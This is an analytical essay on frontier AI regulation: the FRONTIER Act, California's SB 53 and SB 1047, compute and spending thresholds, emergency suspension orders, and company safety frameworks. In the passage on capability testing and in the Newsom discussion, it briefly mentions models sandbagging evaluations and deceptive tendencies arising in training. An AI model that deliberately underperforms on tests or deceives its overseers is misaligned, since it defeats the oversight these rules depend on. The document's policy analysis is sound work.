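| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

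Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and, over the past 36 months, has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI, most of it investors' money. It would pass both of the bill's tests for a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a safety plan, pay for an annual audit and register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it would not need an IVO. The Under Secretary, a new official, would run most of the system.

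In California, the same laboratory counts as a frontier developer but not a large one. Even if it had earned the whole $60 million in a single year, it would be far below the state's $500 million revenue threshold. It would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety plan.

The federal test makes more sense for this laboratory, because a model doesn't become safer when few people pay for it. But the bill requires both revenue and spending, which also leaves gaps. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier. So would a retailer that trained a frontier model for $800 million, whatever its retail revenue, although that revenue would make it a large developer in California. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower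 them, so closing either gap would require another act of Congress.

Registration demands less than the licensing Anderljung and colleagues considered. A large developer could not legally build or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model. The Under Secretary would not have to approve the model before release. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which a company spending $1 billion on AI could easily pay for years. The penalties for breaking the rules on safety plans and audits are up to 100 times higher.

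### Two borrowings from general risk management

Under the bill, a large developer's plan would have to explain which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. The plan would also have to cover theft of model weights and incident response.

The plan must explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry frameworks for reducing risk. The bill doesn't name any, but NIST's framework and the ISO standards are obvious candidates. SB 53 has a similar requirement. A developer could therefore take its procedures for assigning responsibility and recording decisions from NIST, then add its own tests for weapons and hacking.

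The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for these plans, and would review them every year. This is close to the approach in *From Principles to Rules*, since Congress would list the topics and an official would fill in the details as knowledge improved. It goes further than SB 53, which leaves most of the details to the developer.

The FRONTIER Act also borrows its test for acceptable risk. A very large developer's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it uses likelihood and magnitude, as NIST's definition of risk does. NIST, however, leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance.

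A developer can meet this standard without adding every safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the hacking model would bring $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the benefits are twenty times greater and the safeguards are acceptable. Now suppose another filter, costing $50 million a year, would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected losses a year, ten times its cost, but the standard would not require it.

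In negligence cases, courts often apply a different test. The court in the tugboat case weighed the price of a radio against the lost cargo, and did not consider whether shipping coal by sea was worthwhile overall. By the same reasoning, a court might well blame the developer for leaving out the filter, even though the model's total benefits exceeded its total risk.

An IVO would have as much trouble estimating probabilities as a developer using NIST's framework, and would also have to compare deaths with commercial benefits. Two honest organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Even so, the bill would take the final judgement away from the company that profits from the release, whereas NIST's framework leaves it with that company.

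### Auditors and verifiers

The audit and the IVO assessment are easy to mix up. Suppose a developer's plan allows it to release a hacking model if the model breaks into the mock electricity network in fewer than one in ten attempts. An auditor would check that the developer ran the test and respected the limit, while an IVO would judge whether the limit was sensible.

The bill requires the annual auditor to be independent of the developer. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may have access to records, staff and unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on the premises and take no copies. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

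IVOs would need a licence. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. Once hired, an IVO would have to report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months and within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

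Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can update a statute. That is plausible, and writing one set of tests into law would be worse. But each developer would choose its own IVO and might look for a lenient one. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest would have to deal with this, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

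Fathom also describes verifiers under the bill as accountable for real-world outcomes. Their accountability would come mainly from the threat of losing their licence. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier that had assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Since catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could keep its licence for years unless the Under Secretary examined its work closely.

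A negative report from an IVO would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether this was enough. The July text does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may refer to the IVOs' own failings.

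Fathom wants Congress to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The shortage of such powers seems to be the bill's most serious flaw. A developer could receive several bad reports, promise improvements each time and continue to sell the model. Publishing the reports would put pressure on the company, and an IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the bill gives officials little that they could clearly use between publicity and an emergency order.

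### Stopping a model for 45 or 90 days

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the power in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one covers models that a company has never released.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

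The bill's timetable could leave the Secretary only five days after deciding a case to issue a final order. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, after testers find that criminals have obtained a model that can shut down power grids. If the developer waits until the last day, 11 March, to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold it and decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April. If the Secretary missed that date, the bill would bar another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

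These limits protect developers from a long suspension that no one has justified. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might still lose six weeks of business to an order based on weak evidence. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

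The bill is less clear about when the Secretary could use the power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that is present today even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. NIST's advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are "present" has the same ambiguity. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would limit the power to emergencies.

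Emergency orders would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. An order would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights could go on using them. The proliferation problem that Anderljung and colleagues described would remain, and an order would have to come before the weights were published to do much good.

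The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies certainty about the rules but leave the government without a second option if the Commerce Department were slow to act.

### From the Great American AI Act to the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft's definitions already included IVOs and acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

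The June draft combined the frontier rules with measures on many other subjects. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), it would have doubled the fines for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering when criminals used AI. It would also have preempted state laws on AI models for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have given the federal AI safety institute a formal basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

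Saxena explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it up. The catastrophic-risk provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Committee procedure was therefore part of the reason for the separation, along with any theory about how governments should manage risk.

The FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. As *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, and this would include an employee. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. But the employee would have no protection under the bill against losing their job, whereas SB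 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. The Under Secretary would also have to review every developer's report but could ignore one from the public.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) because it recognised that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package might be ready for a vote in December.

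By then the sponsors were no longer working from the same version. Trahan's 19 November release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced the outline that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to help build their successors with little human input) and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

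The midterm elections strengthened Trahan's position by giving Democrats both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Lieu, who will join the House leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier safety rules, but notes that a Republican White House makes the scope and timing uncertain. If the current Congress ends without passing the FRONTIER Act, the bill's supporters will have to choose a version and reintroduce it.

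## Can a compute or spending threshold pick out the dangerous systems?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all start with the same threshold, 10^26 operations of training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Above that, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

### How to count to 10^26

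A language model learns from text that a computer has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, or weight, to predict what comes next. It performs about four more to work out how to change the parameters so that later predictions improve. Engineers therefore estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

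C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. With that many tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the American threshold.

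A compute threshold doesn't take into account the subject of the training text. European officials would look at a larger model before a smaller one even if the larger had been trained on greeting cards and the smaller on virology.

An outsider can check the figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

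The count is less straightforward for some newer designs. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only part of its network. If it has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what its full size would suggest. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy at the time explained how to treat such models.

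Lawmakers also have to decide which work counts as training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. But by 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include fine-tuning. Developers also use computing power to generate artificial training text and to restart runs that crash. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether either should count, and two states could give different answers about the same model.

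### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main argument is that regulators can apply a compute threshold before training begins. Training runs are expensive, so developers plan them in detail and can tell officials the likely total compute in advance. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rules, while keeping the same methods, will generally get a weaker and less dangerous model.

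The threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. They used an optimistic rental price and left out salaries and failed experiments, so the real cost of developing such a model is higher.

A direct test of whether a model can attack a power grid would be better evidence of the risk than training compute, but a developer can run that test only once training is under way. A model that fails may have needed a better prompt, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies can also choose tests that make their models look safe. These problems matter less when testing follows a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler propose. Compute would determine which developers must notify the government and test for dangerous capabilities,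 and the test results would determine which safeguards they need.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, and fewer errors tend to bring more capabilities. More capabilities tend to bring more risk, depending on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Each of these links is loose, so the link between compute and risk is looser still. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only duties that impose little burden. Reporting to an official is such a duty, but a ban would need much better evidence.

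Other areas of law also use thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although the risks do not change abruptly at that number. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argued in comments to California's working group on frontier models that most characteristics governments regulate are continuous, and that governments set thresholds for them anyway.

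Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, adds that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. If that pattern holds, a new dangerous capability will probably appear first in a model above the threshold, where somebody has a duty to look for it. The pattern gives less assurance that the capability will still be limited to models above the threshold two years later.

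### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's essay makes the fullest case against compute thresholds, which she called "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found that small models were improving very quickly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Hooker credited better data and training methods.

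These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they rank models by parameters alone, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly twice as many as training a 176-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more training compute. All of these models were also trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so we can learn little from their rankings about frontier models.

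Hooker is more convincing on the choice of number. No government had explained why it picked 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which skills a model will gain at a given scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the only specialised American threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold about sixfold but did not appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

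Heim and Koessler also have doubts about the biological threshold. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a general compute threshold will miss some of the tools that might matter most for a pandemic. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would be a clumsy remedy, because it would cover a great many laboratories.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and would add an index of several performance measures. Using a percentage would keep the threshold from becoming obsolete. But it would cover the same share of models each year whether none or most of them were dangerous, and a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

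### Thinking for longer, and learning from a teacher

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that spends time reasoning before it answers. Using more computing power while it answered, known as inference compute, improved its answers without further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that o1 undermined the assumption behind compute thresholds. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 on both within months.

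*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model below a law's training threshold could perform as well as one above it if somebody spends enough on running it. The paper acknowledges that a model of GPT-4's standard might make little use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, but it also reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. Lawmakers could count inference compute towards the threshold, but then whether a model is covered might depend on which customer is using it.

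Hooker's paper and Heim and Koessler's both cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can improve a trained model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the ranking of models changes little. That is a good answer if the aim is to find the most capable models. It is less reassuring for an electricity company, because a model that can shut down its network is just as dangerous when a more capable one exists.

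Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its answers to train a smaller "student". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying below 10^25 operations. Staying below that number may not help the developer in Europe, since officials there can also classify a model by its capabilities. The FRONTIER Act has no such alternative. A large developer's safety plan would have to cover each of its frontier models, and a student below 10^26 might not count as one, even if the teacher does.

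*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, inference and fine-tuning among the main ways to get around a compute threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The FRONTIER Act handles fine-tuning reasonably well because it counts the original training run toward a model's total. Somebody who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds a little training therefore still has a frontier model, although regulators would have to find that person.

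How quickly a capability spreads also matters. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after the first version of o1, and anyone could download the weights. This example covers only one technique, and an open model may match a closed one at mathematics but lag at other tasks. But if open models follow within months, a threshold that identifies only the first model with a dangerous skill gives defenders only months to prepare.

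Some capable models may escape the threshold, while a growing number of ordinary ones will cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year rising. In mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Officials who planned to examine a handful of systems closely may face dozens, most of them no longer near the frontier.

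Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier essay by Ball, adds that thresholds give developers one more incentive to use less compute. That incentive is probably small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that an efficient developer saves anyway. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but still favors fixing the thresholds, because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. That seems right for reporting duties, but compute was already doubtful in 2024 as the only test of which models need safeguards, and it is worse now.

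### A threshold that can only go up

Heim and Koessler explain why greater efficiency doesn't by itself show whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also bring that capability within reach of startups and universities, which a lower threshold would burden. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^26 operations but don't change what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do. A regulator who raises the threshold because chips are cheaper spares companies paperwork but accepts more risk.

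The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to weigh all of these factors at least once every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set the threshold at the level that best separated models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, so an official who found evidence for a lower one could only leave it unchanged and publish the reasons.

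Suppose that training a model that can break into a power grid takes 10^26 operations in 2026, and that the compute needed halves every year. It would then take 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 and about 6.3 × 10^24 in 2030, the amount used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. A company that trained only models of that size would never become a frontier developer under the bill. It would not have to publish a safety plan or report an incident, although its model could do what had justified the rules in 2026. If the compute needed fell more slowly, the same problem would arise later.

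Allowing only increases is defensible, because small developers might reasonably fear an agency that could extend its authority to them, and Congress may prefer to keep that decision for itself. Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to rise as officials learn that some of the models they cover are harmless. If the forecast of 81 models is roughly correct, the Under Secretary will have good reason to raise the threshold.

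But raising the threshold to cover fewer models would also exempt any dangerous ones that fell below it, and the official could not reverse the increase. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary on the bill, expects the new office to be short of resources. An understaffed office would be tempted to raise the threshold just to reduce its workload.

Congress could set stricter conditions for lowering the threshold than for raising it, such as requiring published evidence that models below it have a named dangerous capability. The EU already lets the European Commission raise or lower its threshold to keep up with the state of the art.

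### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating frontier companies rather than trying to identify dangerous models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be responsible for its riskier activities as a whole, including those that aren't tied to a single model.

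Ball and Ramakrishnan think bank regulation is a better model for AI rules than drug regulation, because AI companies change their systems constantly. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Many of the rules for banks apply to the institution, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

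Some risks have little to do with the size of a model. A spy might steal a training method without taking the weights. Dozens of small models working together might do what none could do alone. A company could also combine a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a weaker model that knows about them, and both might comply with a rule that assesses models individually.

Company-based rules also avoid having to define what counts as a new model. Developers alter and recombine models all the time, so a law that requires a report on every new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report separately on major decisions made between those reports.

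The table applies each test by itself to five invented cases.

| Case | EU compute line, 10^25 | US compute line, 10^26 | Company line, $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup spends $200 million a year and trains the 400-billion-parameter model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A developer spends $10 billion a year and trains only small reasoning models, at 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
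| A laboratory with no revenue spends $1.7 billion a year and trains a model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A retailer spends $800 million on one model at 2 × 10^26 and nothing else on AI | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A university trains a biological model at 5 × 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A company could try to avoid a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that any such attempt would be easy to notice. The FRONTIER Act likewise adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates.

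A spending threshold would miss many developers of dangerous models if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have "any very good answer" to how to regulate those systems. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would need their own rules in any case. Like a compute test, a spending test also becomes less reliable as methods improve, because a more efficient developer spends less.

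The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by adding revenue and spending tests to its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the bill's coverage of well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. The June draft used revenue alone, so such a laboratory could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The July text would still place it in the lowest tier, but would require it to report incidents from the day it crossed the compute threshold.

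### Governor Newsom's objection to size

Compute and spending thresholds both select models by size. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected size as a basis for regulation when he vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, on 29 September 2024. The bill, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. California's attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to do so caused harm.

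Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

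Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if it rested on evidence.

The argument that risk depends on how a model is used is strong for present harms. A small model that decides who gets a loan can discriminate as badly as a large one, and how much that matters depends on the setting. Heim and Koessler agree, and say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk. A programmer might use a model capable of hacking at home, with no sensitive data and no critical decision involved, and still find a way into the power grid. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies such as deception may arise in training, and that the customer who later uses the model is unlikely to detect them.

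They also doubt that rules on how AI is used are less burdensome. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, the bill might have required a company that advertised a job on social media to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad.

Newsom was right that the bill left a gap for smaller models, but his veto left both large and small models without frontier rules in California. Wiener replied that the companies building the technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, but he described them as dealing with specific, known risks.

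Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law requires less of developers because it omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, these lighter requirements make the crude threshold easier to defend.

### What happened when Congress raised a line for banks

American banking law shows what can happen below a raised threshold. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Supporters wanted to free medium-sized banks from rules meant for the largest ones. Silicon Valley Bank grew to about $209 billion in assets, still below the new threshold, and collapsed in March 2023.

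Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. It found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix the weaknesses they did find. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that the way the Fed tailored its rules after the 2018 law had lowered standards, added complexity and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

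Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review with staff who had not supervised the bank. According to Sagalow (2023), he concluded that stronger standards should apply to more firms. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* interpreted the report as an attempt to blame the 2018 reform. An agency reviewing its own failure has a reason to blame Congress, but three of the four findings concerned the bank's managers or the Fed's supervisors. The review cannot establish that the old threshold would have saved the bank.

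The comparison with AI is strongest on what happens when a threshold is raised to reduce burdens. Institutions just below the new threshold may still be able to do a great deal of damage, and officials may take the change as a signal to relax oversight. The Silicon Valley Bank case is also a warning for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which borrows from bank regulation, because the threshold the bank stayed below measured the company's size.

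The comparison with banking is weaker on oversight of firms below the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank still had supervisors, who had found some of its problems, and the 2018 law let the Fed apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets if it judged them necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer below the compute threshold would have no supervisor, and the Under Secretary could not apply the rules to it.

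## How well do developers' own safety policies manage catastrophic risk?

Once a law's thresholds classify a company as a large frontier developer, its main duty is to write a safety plan and follow it. Most of the leading companies had a plan before any law required one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dates the first frontier safety policies to late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many more companies promised to publish a policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve that had done so and six, including the French company Mistral, that had not.

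California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both build on developers' own safety policies. If developers write vague policies, regulators will have little to enforce.

### Deciding before the test

A frontier safety policy is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, tests new models for it, and states in advance which safeguards a positive result will trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists features that these policies commonly share, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

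OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical in hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

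The model in our example broke into one mock electricity network, so it might be rated High rather than Critical. OpenAI could then keep training and testing it, and would need the extra safeguards only before release.

A company using NIST's framework can wait until it sees a test result to decide how to respond. A frontier safety policy commits the company before anyone knows how capable the model is or how much a delay would cost. This is the best argument for these policies, but it holds only if the commitment is specific, and a word like "sufficiently" leaves a lot open. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

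### Why the policies cover so few risks

The Frontier Model Forum gives four reasons for treating a risk separately from a company's other AI risks:

- the model makes the danger materially worse than existing tools such as search engines do;
- the harm could be severe and widespread;
- there is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely;
- the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

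A model that helps an amateur make a nerve agent meets all four conditions. A biased lending model does real damage, but the bank can usually find the pattern, correct it and compensate the applicants. Halting development is a drastic step that makes most sense where nobody could repair the damage.

The Forum members' policies all cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced hacking; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere, which are outside the Forum, emphasise risks specific to particular fields as well as catastrophic ones.

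The Forum's threshold for severe harm is also higher than California's. It describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, while SB 53 starts at $1 billion. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could therefore count as a catastrophe under the law but fall below the threshold in a company's own policy.

These reasons justify a short list, but the companies decide what goes on it. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, for example, while the Anthropic policy in force in 2025 left out highly persuasive models because the company thought the danger was not well enough understood. Cohere excludes nuclear risks, radiological risks and self-copying AI systems because it considers the research immature. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 gave more than a minimal explanation of what they had excluded. Immature research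 is a weak reason for leaving out a risk, since the policies exist partly to prepare for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

### What an aviation engineer would miss

In a 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues credited the policies with features that general risk standards lack, such as tests with consequences fixed in advance. They also found familiar parts of risk management missing or underdeveloped. International standards distinguish the managers accountable for a risk from the people who oversee those managers. The policies often name someone responsible, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but most don't make clear whether that person will have enough staff and money to do the job.

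Another gap concerns residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards are in place. If the hacking model succeeded in 30% of its attempts on the mock network, the developer might add a filter that refuses most hacking requests. Under the standards, the developer would then test how well the filter works, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it was acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers who weigh this risk against the model's benefits also explain how they do so.

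Ziosi and colleagues (2026) distinguish problems that nobody knows how to solve from agreed practices that companies have failed to adopt. Nobody has a reliable method for turning a 30% success rate into an annual probability of a blackout. But a company that hasn't decided who can stop a release has failed to adopt an agreed practice.

The paper also shows that the choice of standard matters. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues rely mainly on Guide 51 and do not count insurance or risk acceptance as mitigation. NIST allows both responses, though neither prevents the harm itself.

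SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and her co-authors worked, has a framework of its own that combines the if-then rules with methods from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The developer first states the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For the hacking model, the sums might look like this:

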